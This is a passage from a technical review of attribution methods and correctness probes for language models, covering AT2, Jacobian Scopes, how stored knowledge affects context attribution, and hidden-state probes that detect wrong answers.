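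Attention heads also differ greatly in which tokens they attend to. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini reads a football report and answers a question about the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all heads mixes the useful ones with the rest, and in this example the token with the highest average score seems arbitrary.

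Averaged attention works nearly as well as deletion methods for some models and very poorly for others, and the weights alone don't show which case applies. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) reports results on math problems for Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text. Removing the five regions with the highest attention produced a drop of 0.31, compared with 0.72 for the five regions chosen by a gradient method and 0.08 for five random ones.

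### Learning a weight for each head

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, keeps the attention weights but learns how much each head should count. The score of a source s, which may be a token or a sentence, is

score of s = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ · aₗₕ(s)

where aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficients θₗₕ belong to the model and stay the same for every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so it needs 1,024 of them.

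To collect training data, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 example prompts, blocked attention to 32 random halves of the tokens in each, and recorded the probability of the original answer each time. They started with equal coefficients, which is equivalent to averaging attention, and adjusted them to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the unblocked tokens and the logit of that probability. The large coefficients ended up in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but were spread more evenly across layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

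Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two models and four context datasets, with 400 examples from each. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, attributing the final response to the model's own written reasoning. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient score on both top-5 log-probability drop and LDS. It performed about as well as a ContextCite-style linear model fitted separately to each answer using many deletions, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention does badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself. The comparison with gradients somewhat favors AT2, because AT2 was trained on the deletion effects that both metrics measure.

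AT2 scores the context for an answer in less than half the time of one forward pass, while deletion needs at least 32 passes for similar quality. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, so AT2 uses less total compute than 32 deletions per answer after roughly 2,000 answers. AT2 is fast enough to make pruning a context before answering practical. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers more than pruning by averaged attention or by 32 deletions.

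AT2 scores are better for ranking sources than for judging whether the context mattered at all. AT2 is trained on correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, so its scores need not match the actual size of the removal effects. A head's attention weights also always sum to 1, so a passage can receive attention even when the model would have given the same answer without it.

### Changing the attribution target

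Jacobian Scopes are three gradient scores that share one formula and differ in their attribution target. Let y be the final hidden state at the last position of the prompt, after the model's last normalization step, and let W be the matrix that turns it into logits, z = Wy. The Jacobian Jₜ contains the rate of change of every coordinate of y with respect to every coordinate of token t's embedding. For Llama-3.2 1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 coordinates, computing it in full would take 2,048 backward passes. Choosing a single direction v in advance reduces this to one:

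influence of t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The influence is the most y can move along v, per unit of change, when token t's embedding changes slightly. It is never negative and, like any gradient, it describes the effect of small changes, not of deleting the token. The backward pass is fast because it skips the gradients of the model's weights. In one example it took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

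Semantic Scope sets v to the row of W for one chosen word, which makes that word's logit the target. In a sentence about a person's politics, it traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". However, a context token that raised every logit equally would get a high score without changing any probability.

Fisher Scope has the whole prediction as its target. The usual measure of how far a prediction has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. At its minimum it is flat, so an ordinary gradient of it would give every token a score of zero. Liu and colleagues therefore use its curvature, which depends on the predicted probabilities p through the Fisher information matrix:

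F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

The direction v is the leading eigenvector of F, the direction in which moving y slightly changes the prediction most. On average, v accounts for only about 37% of the total sensitivity, but adding 255 more directions improved the test results only slightly.

This target suits cases with several good answers. When a Llama-3.2 model translated Dante, it predicted "world" with high probability, and Fisher Scope attributed the prediction to the Italian "mondo". For a phrase without a word-by-word equivalent, the model spread its probability over several possible wordings, and Fisher Scope found influence from several source words. Semantic Scope would have had to explain one arbitrarily chosen wording.

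### Hidden-state length as inverse temperature

Temperature Scope has the sharpness of the prediction as its target. Any hidden state is the product of its length β = ‖y‖ and a direction ŷ of length 1. The logits are then z = βẑ, where ẑ = Wŷ, and the softmax gives

pᵢ = exp(βẑᵢ) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ exp(βẑⱼ)

This is the formula for sampling at temperature 1/β, so a longer hidden state acts like a lower temperature. With ẑ held fixed, the entropy is

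H = ln Z − β·E[ẑ]

where E[ẑ] is the average of ẑ under p. The derivative of ln Z with respect to β is E[ẑ], and the derivative of E[ẑ] is the variance of ẑ under p. The two E[ẑ] terms cancel, which leaves

dH/dβ = −β·Var(ẑ)

Unless all the logits are equal, the variance is positive, so entropy falls as β rises. For example, logits of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and an entropy of 0.58. Multiplying both logits by 3 gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and lowers the entropy to 0.19. The ranking of the two tokens does not change.

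Temperature Scope scores tokens by the gradient of β, which is equivalent to setting v = ŷ. If ẑ is held fixed, the gradient of the entropy equals the gradient of β multiplied by −β·Var(ẑ). This factor is the same for every token, so both gradients rank the tokens identically.

Holding ẑ fixed is a strong condition, because changing a word normally changes the direction of the hidden state too. If a word moved the logits from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) without altering β, the entropy would rise from 0.58 to 0.69, but Temperature Scope would assign the word no influence. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that Liu and colleagues tested, length and direction can't vary independently. The last normalization step rescales the hidden state to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, so the length of y changes only when its direction does. Temperature Scope therefore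 captures one component of the change in entropy, and experiments are needed to determine whether that component is informative.

Liu and colleagues recommend it mainly for number sequences, where the predicted probabilities form a bell curve over neighboring numbers and β is inversely proportional to the curve's variance. They had Llama-3.2 1B continue series of two-digit numbers. When the series came from the Lorenz system, a chaotic model from atmospheric science, the influential tokens were in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. This fits a conjecture that language models forecast by finding the best match in the history and copying what followed it.

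### Tests on six models

The quantitative tests use two datasets with 1,000 passages each. LAMBADA consists of stories whose last word is predictable only from the wider passage. IWSLT2017 contains German text with an English translation, and the model predicts the translation's last word. Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros, measured how much the log-probability of the correct word changed, and combined the three results into one number. A more negative number means the method found tokens that mattered more. Randomly chosen tokens scored between −0.18 and −0.42.

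| Model | Dataset | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | LAMBADA | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| | IWSLT2017 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| | IWSLT2017 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | LAMBADA | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
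| | IWSLT2017 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| | IWSLT2017 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| | IWSLT2017 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | LAMBADA | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| | IWSLT2017 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

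For each row, Liu and colleagues compared the best Scope with the better of the two older methods, passage by passage. The Scope did significantly better in 10 of the 12 rows, one row was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B. Picking from three Scopes but only two older methods favors the Scopes a little. However, Fisher Scope alone has a better average than both older methods in 11 rows. The ten significant gains are mostly small, between 0.03 and 0.16.

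Fisher and Temperature Scope do surprisingly well, given that the test measures the correct word's log-probability and neither method uses that word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that change the whole prediction are also the ones on which its likely words depend. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that the three methods that do use the correct word explain its logit, whereas its log-probability also depends on the logits of competing words. The comparison doesn't include a gradient of the log-probability itself, which would have been a fairer baseline.

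The results also depend on what replaces the removed tokens. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 cases, including the one that integrated gradients had won with zeros. For the Gemma models, however, the methods scored almost the same. On LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, all five scored −0.80 or −0.81, while choosing tokens at random scored −0.63.

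### Sharp predictions and correct ones

Temperature Scope can identify the words that made a prediction sharp, whether or not the prediction is correct. Suppose a model guesses that Clara Wendt was born in Vienna because it links Austrian scientists with that city, when she was born in Graz. The word "Austrian" might have sharpened the guess, and if it did, a high score for that word would be accurate. Logits of 3 and 0 give an entropy of 0.19 whichever of the two tokens is correct.

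The number sequences include Brownian motion, a random walk in which any resemblance between earlier and recent stretches is coincidental and doesn't help predict what comes next. When a drop early in one such series happened to resemble a drop just before the forecast, Temperature Scope showed irregular peaks of influence in the history. Liu and colleagues interpret these peaks as the model treating chance repetitions as meaningful, and compare this to an amateur stock trader who sees signals in random price movements.

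These scores also don't show where in the network a judgment of correctness is represented, because the Jacobian combines the effects of all the layers between the embeddings and the final hidden state. A gradient of the final prediction could entirely miss information about correctness that exists at a middle layer but has little effect on the next token's probabilities.

A spread-out prediction is just as ambiguous. The model was uncertain about the Dante phrase because the translation had several acceptable wordings, so high entropy there did not show that it had misunderstood the Italian.

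## When the model already knows what the context says

Deletion, gradients and attention all score a passage by its relation to one particular model, so the scores depend on what that model learned in training. Suppose a passage states the answer to a question, and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.98 with the passage in its prompt. If the fact is also in the weights, deleting the passage might lower the probability only to 0.95. If it isn't, the probability might fall to 0.04. The removal effects are

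known fact: ln 0.98 − ln 0.95 = 0.03

unknown fact: ln 0.98 − ln 0.04 = 3.20

The passage supports the answer equally well in both cases, but the second score is about a hundred times the first. An irrelevant passage could also score 0.03, so you can't tell from the score alone that the model knew the fact.

Stored knowledge also limits how high the score can go. No probability exceeds 1, so if the answer still has probability q after the deletion, the removal effect is at most −ln q. For q = 0.95 that maximum is 0.05, however clearly the passage states the answer. ContextCite's logit scale stretches differences between high probabilities, which brings the two cases closer together, at 0.95 and 7.07.

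A fact stored in the model's weights acts like a duplicate of the supporting passage that can't be deleted. Shapley values give credit to duplicates in the prompt because some subsets of the context leave out the other copy, but no subset removes the fact from the weights. So when the model knows the fact and no other passage bears on the answer, the Shapley value of the supporting passage is also 0.03.

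### An experiment with controlled knowledge

Testing attribution methods on facts a model already knows requires a record of what it has learned, and developers of open models rarely publish their training data. Trinh and colleagues therefore taught new material to Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B by fine-tuning them on one body of technical text, and kept a second body out of the training. Their test set has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

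For each question, a search found ten candidate passages in the fine-tuning text and ten in text the fine-tuned model had never seen. GPT-4o rated the candidates, and the best three from each source went into the context in random order. GPT-4o then added transitions so that the six passages read as one document, with markers to preserve the boundaries between them.

The models did learn from the fine-tuning. Without context, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

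### Sufficiency and necessity

The first two metrics make up the multiple-choice test on which TracLLM did best. They compare the model's accuracy before fine-tuning in four conditions: with no context (A_none), with the full context (A_full), with only the k highest-scoring passages (A_top), and with the context without those passages (A_rest).

sufficiency = (A_top − A_none) / (A_full − A_none)

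necessity = (A_full − A_rest) / (A_full − A_none)

If accuracy were 0.50 without context, 0.70 with all of it, 0.66 with only the top passage and 0.64 without that passage, sufficiency would be 0.80 and necessity 0.30. The combined score is the square root of their product, here 0.49, so a method with necessity near zero scores low even if its sufficiency is high.

When passages overlap, the accuracy a passage recovers on its own can differ widely from the accuracy lost by deleting it. For Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top passage alone recovers 86% of the accuracy gained from the full context, but deleting it loses only 25%. For ContextCite, the figures are 57% and 7%. Evidently the other five passages can supply much of the same information.

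Small differences in sufficiency and necessity scores for Llama-3-8B deserve little weight. Apart from rounding, every such score for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one-eighth. This suggests that either the full context improved accuracy only slightly or the underlying accuracies were coarsely rounded.

### Agreement between rankings

The third metric compares how a method ranks the six passages for the original model and for the fine-tuned one. Trinh and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, whose standard form is

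RBO = (1 − ρ) Σ ρᵈ⁻¹ · O_d

where the sum runs over depths d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and O_d is the share of the top d passages that the two rankings have in common. With ρ = 0.5, agreement on the first passage gets half the weight, agreement on the top two gets a quarter, and so on.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
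| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on the model's knowledge as well as on the context. The figures are low, and even two random orders of six passages would score about 0.31 to 0.33. AttriBoT and TracLLM barely exceed that on the two smaller models.

However, such a large change could have causes other than new knowledge. When passages overlap, their scores may be close, and any small change in the model could reorder them. If the two models answered a question differently, their rankings would also be explaining different answers. Trinh and colleagues don't report how much the rankings change when a method runs twice on the same model, or after fine-tuning on unrelated text, so it's hard to separate the effect of knowing the facts from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

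The size of the scores is more direct evidence. After fine-tuning, scores from the three methods that use the answer's probability shifted downward, as the calculation for a known fact predicts. Scores from TokenShapley, which compares hidden states, shifted only slightly, although its rankings changed about as much as ContextCite's on the 8-billion-parameter models.

A method could produce the same bad ranking for both models, so another metric takes the harmonic mean of ranking agreement and the combined accuracy score. With the top three passages on Qwen3-8B, TracLLM picks better passages than TokenShapley (0.65 against 0.53), but TokenShapley has the higher harmonic mean (0.47 against 0.45) because its rankings are more stable.

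### Naming the source of a passage

The last metric tests whether attribution scores can distinguish passages that were in the fine-tuning text from passages that were held out. It uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the original model gets wrong. Each method labels each of the six passages "weights" or "context", and the metric is the share of correct labels, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

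None of the four methods produces such labels, so Trinh and colleagues derived them from the scores. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they set negative scores to zero and labeled a passage "context" if it had at least one-sixth of the total. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they divided each positive score by the highest one to get r, and labeled the passage "context" if

r ≥ p(1 − r)

where p, between 0 and 1, measures how well the model can produce the answer without context. If p is 0.95, a passage needs a score of at least 49% of the highest.

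The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B. The labeling rules may have contributed to this failure, because they compare passages only with one another. Scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 give the same shares as 3, 2 and 1, even though the absolute size distinguished the known fact from the unknown one. But Trinh and colleagues also varied the threshold on the scores for the two 8-billion-parameter models, and the AUROC stayed near 0.5 for every method, so the choice of cutoff isn't the main problem.

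The choice of questions better explains the near-chance result. The fine-tuned model can answer all of them without context, so a held-out passage that supports the answer is as redundant as one from the fine-tuning text. If deleting either passage lowers the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.95, both have a removal effect of 0.03, and a classifier cannot use that score to tell them apart. The labels record whether a passage was in the training data, not whether the model used the passage or its memory for this answer. We should therefore expect a near-chance result even from perfectly accurate removal scores. A more informative test would add questions that the model can answer only from a held-out passage.

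Fine-tuning also only approximates pretraining. It exposed the models to a narrow set of texts three times just before the test, whereas pretraining may have exposed them to a fact in many different documents. Trinh and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with other fine-tuning methods and settings. They also define the source-naming test as using questions and answers from the training data. If the models trained on these directly, they could have memorized the answers without learning anything from the passages.

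*Cited but Unused* provides a check using knowledge from ordinary pretraining. It replaces a number or date in the retrieved passages with a false one and asks the question again. The answer counts as coming from memory if the model repeats its original answer, and from the context if it gives the false value. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite with 64 deletion patterns separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.507, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Only 35 answers came from memory, so the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.41 to 0.61). But the result doesn't depend on fine-tuning, and the labels here describe the answers rather than the history of the passages.

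### Error or correct measurement?

Whether a score of 0.03 for a supporting passage is a mistake depends on what "contributed" means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that if a model makes a statement using knowledge from pretraining, context attribution should indicate this by not attributing the statement to any part of the context. They acknowledge that a low score for a supporting source may confuse users, but list it as an unintuitive behavior, separately from the method's failure modes. On this reading, the low score correctly indicates that the model would have been almost as likely to give the same answer without the passage.

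Trinh and colleagues distinguish the effect of a text from the role of the knowledge it contains. The two differ when the model's weights already contain the fact, so the passage isn't its only source. For example, a passage of software documentation correctly says that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library for data analysis. A model that already knows this may give the same answer without the passage. The passage then gets a low score, and a system might discard it even though a user needs it to check the answer. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that supports the correct answer should score highly whether or not the model knows the fact, and that its ranking shouldn't change after fine-tuning.

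This requirement fits awkwardly with the contributive definition of attribution, which Trinh and colleagues also adopt. They describe an attribution score as a property of a context and a model together, so a different model may rightly give a different score. Corroboration, meaning whether the passage supports the answer, stays the same across models. The counterfactual reading seems to describe correctly what removal methods measure. Trinh and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to using the scores to decide which passages are good evidence.

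Even on the counterfactual reading, a low score doesn't show that the model didn't use the passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without context, but when the passages were edited to state false values, it gave the false value in 191 of those cases. The model apparently relied on the original passages for many facts it could recall without them, though following a passage that contradicts memory doesn't prove that it used the passage when the two agreed. Among answers that memory would also have been enough to produce, a probe by Brink and colleagues likewise classified 87.1% as drawn from the context.

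### Citations and rewards

A citation system that drops passages whose removal has little effect on the answer would tend to hide evidence for the facts its model knows best. Users still need that evidence, because an answer from the model's memory is no easier to check than any other. The system could keep those passages by separately testing whether each one supports the answer.

The problem becomes more serious when removal scores are used to train a model. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train a model to cite sentences from a long document without human labels. Let C be the whole document, E the sentences the model cites for a statement, and p the probability of the statement. The reward adds two quantities:

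probability drop = ln p(with C) − ln p(with C minus E)

probability hold = ln p(with E alone) − ln p(with C)

The first is the removal effect of the cited sentences, and the second is highest when those sentences are enough on their own. The terms for the full document cancel, which leaves

reward = ln p(with E alone) − ln p(with C minus E)

For each statement, SelfCite samples ten possible citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues then train the model to prefer these citations to its original ones, starting from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that others had already trained to cite. On a benchmark of five long-document tasks, choosing among ten candidates raised the citation score, which combines precision and recall, from 73.8 to 77.5. Adding preference training before this selection raised it to 79.1.

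The goal is to cite the sentences the model used, but the benchmark uses GPT-4o to judge whether the cited sentences support the statement. The gains therefore show that the reward finds supporting evidence, but they don't show that it identifies where an answer came from.

Trinh and colleagues name SelfCite as a case where treating removal scores as direct evidence could mislead. The opening example shows how misleading this could be, if we assume that the supporting passage alone gives the answer a probability of 0.98 and that an irrelevant passage alone gives the same probability as no context.

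| | Reward for citing the supporting passage | Reward for citing an irrelevant one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact not in the weights | 3.20 | −3.20 | 6.40 |
| Fact in the weights | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.06 |

When the model already knows the fact, the difference in reward shrinks but doesn't reverse, so choosing the highest reward still selects the right citation. But other effects of shortening the context, such as a change in how the model phrases its answer, could outweigh a difference of 0.06. Preference training wouldn't correct for this, because SelfCite uses the reward to pick the preferred citation, not to weight the training pairs. Small differences can still be informative. In one example from Chuang and colleagues, the reward was 0.578 for the correct set of sentences and 0.547 for a set that replaced one of them with a wrong one.

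A citation can account for duplicate sentences in the document by including all of them. In the earlier example with two duplicates, citing one gives a reward of 0, because the other supports the answer just as well, while citing both gives 2.94. But if the model also learned the fact in training, no citation can include that copy, because it is stored in the weights.

Researchers are also using likelihoods to reward searching. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) scores a set of retrieved documents by the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, given only the question and the documents. It leaves out the model's reasoning, which could raise the score by hinting at possible answers. A document that repeats a fact the model already knows would barely raise the score. That may be useful for training a model to search only when it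 needs to, but the same reward would do little to train a citation system to find evidence for such facts.

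## Reading correctness from hidden states

Unlike an attribution method, a correctness probe has to learn from answers that researchers have already checked.

### Building a probe

Orgad and colleagues used a typical method. They took questions with known answers from ten datasets, usually 10,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered them in free text. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. On one dataset this rule rejected too many correct answers, so they used a language model to label the answers instead.

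Orgad and colleagues next chose token positions. They define the exact answer tokens as those whose change would alter the answer's correctness, whatever text follows. If a reply contained the reference answer, they found these tokens with a simple search. Otherwise they used a language model to extract the short answer from the long one. They dropped questions where extraction failed, because the failure itself could have indicated that the answer was wrong.

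The probe is a logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it computes

p = σ(θ·h + b), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

where θ is a list of weights, one per coordinate of h, and b is a constant. Training chooses θ and b to make the known labels as likely as possible, with a penalty on large weights. With θ = (2, −1) and b = 0, the state (1, 0.5) gets a probability of 0.82 and the state (0.2, 1) gets 0.35. The weights θ define a direction, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. A simpler method skips the regression and sets θ to the average hidden state of correct answers minus the average for wrong ones.

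A linear probe can read only linearly accessible information, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) points out. A poor result therefore doesn't prove that the hidden state lacks the information.

### Checking a probe

Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so a probe can fit its training answers perfectly without learning anything general. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to the answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to about 200 trivia questions. The probe's AUROC was 1.00 on those answers and 0.85 on held-out questions. If the data include several answers to one question, they all have to go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe can memorize which questions are hard.

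Choosing the layer and position requires its own validation data. The best of several hundred combinations will score well partly by luck, so its score on the data used to choose it will overstate how well it performs on new data.

Another control is to shuffle the labels randomly and repeat the whole procedure. The AUROC on held-out questions should then be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher value means information about the test answers has leaked into the training.

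The wording of a question may already reveal that it is hard, so a text-only baseline helps show whether the hidden states are needed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ran this comparison on a model that passes text through the same layers several times. It used the first 48 tokens of responses that had not stated an answer by that point. Hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens. The difference of 0.12 has a wide 95% interval, from 0.03 to 0.21, because only 45 of the 412 answers tested were wrong. The paper also reports that, across questions, hidden states don't beat every method that reads only the visible text.

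### Two early methods

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's hidden states to classify statements as true or false. Researchers supplied most of the statements, so the classifier mainly tested whether the model represents true and false input differently. Detecting a model's own mistakes is a related but separate task.

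Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a method without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023). It pairs each statement with its negation. If the probe gives the statement a probability p⁺ of being true and the negation p⁻, training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

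Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so the researcher has to find out afterwards whether a high or low value means "true". More seriously, any property with opposite values in the two halves of a pair fits the loss as well as truth does.

### Reading the map

Orgad and colleagues trained probes at different layers and at positions from the end of the question to the end of the answer, and measured each probe's AUROC. AUROC is high immediately after the question, falls as the reply begins, peaks at the exact answer tokens, and rises again more weakly near the end. Probes on middle and later layers usually do best. The pattern was similar across nearly all the models and datasets.

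The columns don't all measure the same thing. A probe at the end of the question, before any answer exists, gives the same score whether the model then writes "Graz" or "Vienna". A high AUROC in that column means the probe predicts which questions the model tends to get right. At the exact answer tokens, a probe can also use information about the particular answer.

A signal can also appear in many cells after the one where the model computed it, because much of the information in earlier layers and positions carries over to later ones. A bright cell therefore doesn't show where the model computed the signal. Two equally bright cells may reflect different features, because each has its own probe.

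The table gives AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models. Winobias tests whether a model can tell which person a pronoun refers to when a gender stereotype may suggest the wrong one.

| Method | Mistral-7B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
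| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer scores highest in every column, but its lead over the model's own probabilities depends on the model. For the versions of Mistral and Llama without instruction tuning, hidden states added little on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. The lowest token probability in the exact answer scored 0.85 for Mistral, against 0.84 for the probe, and both methods scored 0.82 for Llama.

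Supplying documents made errors harder to detect. On HotpotQA, the exact-answer probe reached 0.80 to 0.85 when the four models answered from memory, and 0.74 to 0.77 when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia text.

### Transfer between tasks

Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. If a probe ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.3, they counted it as 0.7 because they reasoned that the signal was present but reversed. This scoring was generous, since someone using the detector on a new task would need labels to discover the reversal.

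Most combinations still scored above 0.5, but the lowest logit in the exact answer, which needs no training, did nearly as well or better in most cases. The probes therefore seem to have transferred mainly what the output already showed, rather than a general truth signal. They transferred better between tasks that use similar skills, such as two sets of factual recall questions or two common-sense tasks. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one.

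### Correct answers the model rarely gives

The same probe can be used to choose between different answers to one question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and kept the one that the exact-answer probe scored highest. When they asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once, and the probe scored "Blaenavon" highest.

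On TriviaQA as a whole, the answer chosen with the probe was correct 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's default answer and 67% for its most frequent one. The gains were largest on questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but produced the right one at least once. On those questions, the answer chosen with the probe was correct 53% of the time, compared with 15% for one chosen at random.

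The comparison on that group favors the probe, because the group includes only questions where the most frequent answer is wrong. Where the model was mostly right, following the probe instead of taking the most frequent answer lowered accuracy from 99% to 89%. In Mistral-7B without instruction tuning, the probe brought no overall gain on TriviaQA (62%, against 63% for the most frequent answer). The hidden states sometimes distinguish a correct answer that the model rarely gives, but less often than the Welsh example might suggest.

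Errors that a model makes repeatedly are also hard to detect. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict how a model's 30 answers to a question would be distributed. On TriviaQA, the probes identified questions that produced many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions with one dominant wrong answer.

### Choosing the layer and position

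Finding the exact answer tokens in a long reply can require a second model. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead uses the last token of the reply's first sentence, since models often state the answer early. It avoids the last token of the whole reply because the text may have drifted or become repetitive by then. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) uses validation data to choose a layer, and measures how much each attention and feed-forward block raises the logit of the token the model emits.

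In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a usable direction using only fifty questions. They appended each possible answer to its question and took the hidden state at the last token. For each question, they subtracted the average state of the wrong answers from the state of the right one, then averaged these differences across questions. They scored each new answer by taking the dot product of its hidden state with the average difference. Logistic regression on the same examples gave accuracies within about 2 percentage points of this method's.

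When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the state with no answer instead of the states with wrong answers, the differences were more consistent from question to question but much less useful. The resulting direction mostly reflected the presence of an answer. In Gemma-2-2B, selecting answers with this direction gave 27.6% accuracy on four-option science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, barely above chance. The direction based on wrong answers reached 66.5%, and choosing the most probable answer reached 44.4%.

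In five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the layer chosen by validation was between 56% and 70% of the way through the network. Armstrong and colleagues call this depth universal, but their search started at about 60%, so a better layer may lie earlier. The selection was also noisy. For Llama-3.2-1B, the chosen layer gave 44.7% accuracy, while a later layer gave 53.2%.

How well the method works depends on the format of the answers. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model read supplied answers to ARC-Challenge questions, the direction separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the answer's probability. But using the direction to choose among five freely written answers to TriviaQA questions changed accuracy from 36.0% to 35.3%, when perfect choices would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the difference between short supplied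 answers and full sentences.

### One direction or several

Armstrong and colleagues compared directions for the benchmarks ARC-Challenge, high-school biology, and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most cosines were below 0.17 and the highest was 0.31, so they concluded that models represent different kinds of correctness separately.

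The cosines are only weak evidence for this. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.15 may still reflect some shared structure. With only fifty questions per benchmark, noise would also make the estimated directions differ even if the underlying directions were the same.

Low cosines also don't rule out transfer. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction beat answer probabilities on biology by 20 points. Transfer to a new dataset depends on how far apart its right and wrong answers lie along the original direction, relative to their spread, so a small separation is enough if the spread is also small. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction gained between 5 and 13 points in the three smallest models, while TruthfulQA's own direction gained 38 to 45. On HellaSwag,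 which asks for the most natural continuation of a text, the ARC direction did worse than answer probabilities by 11 to 27 points.

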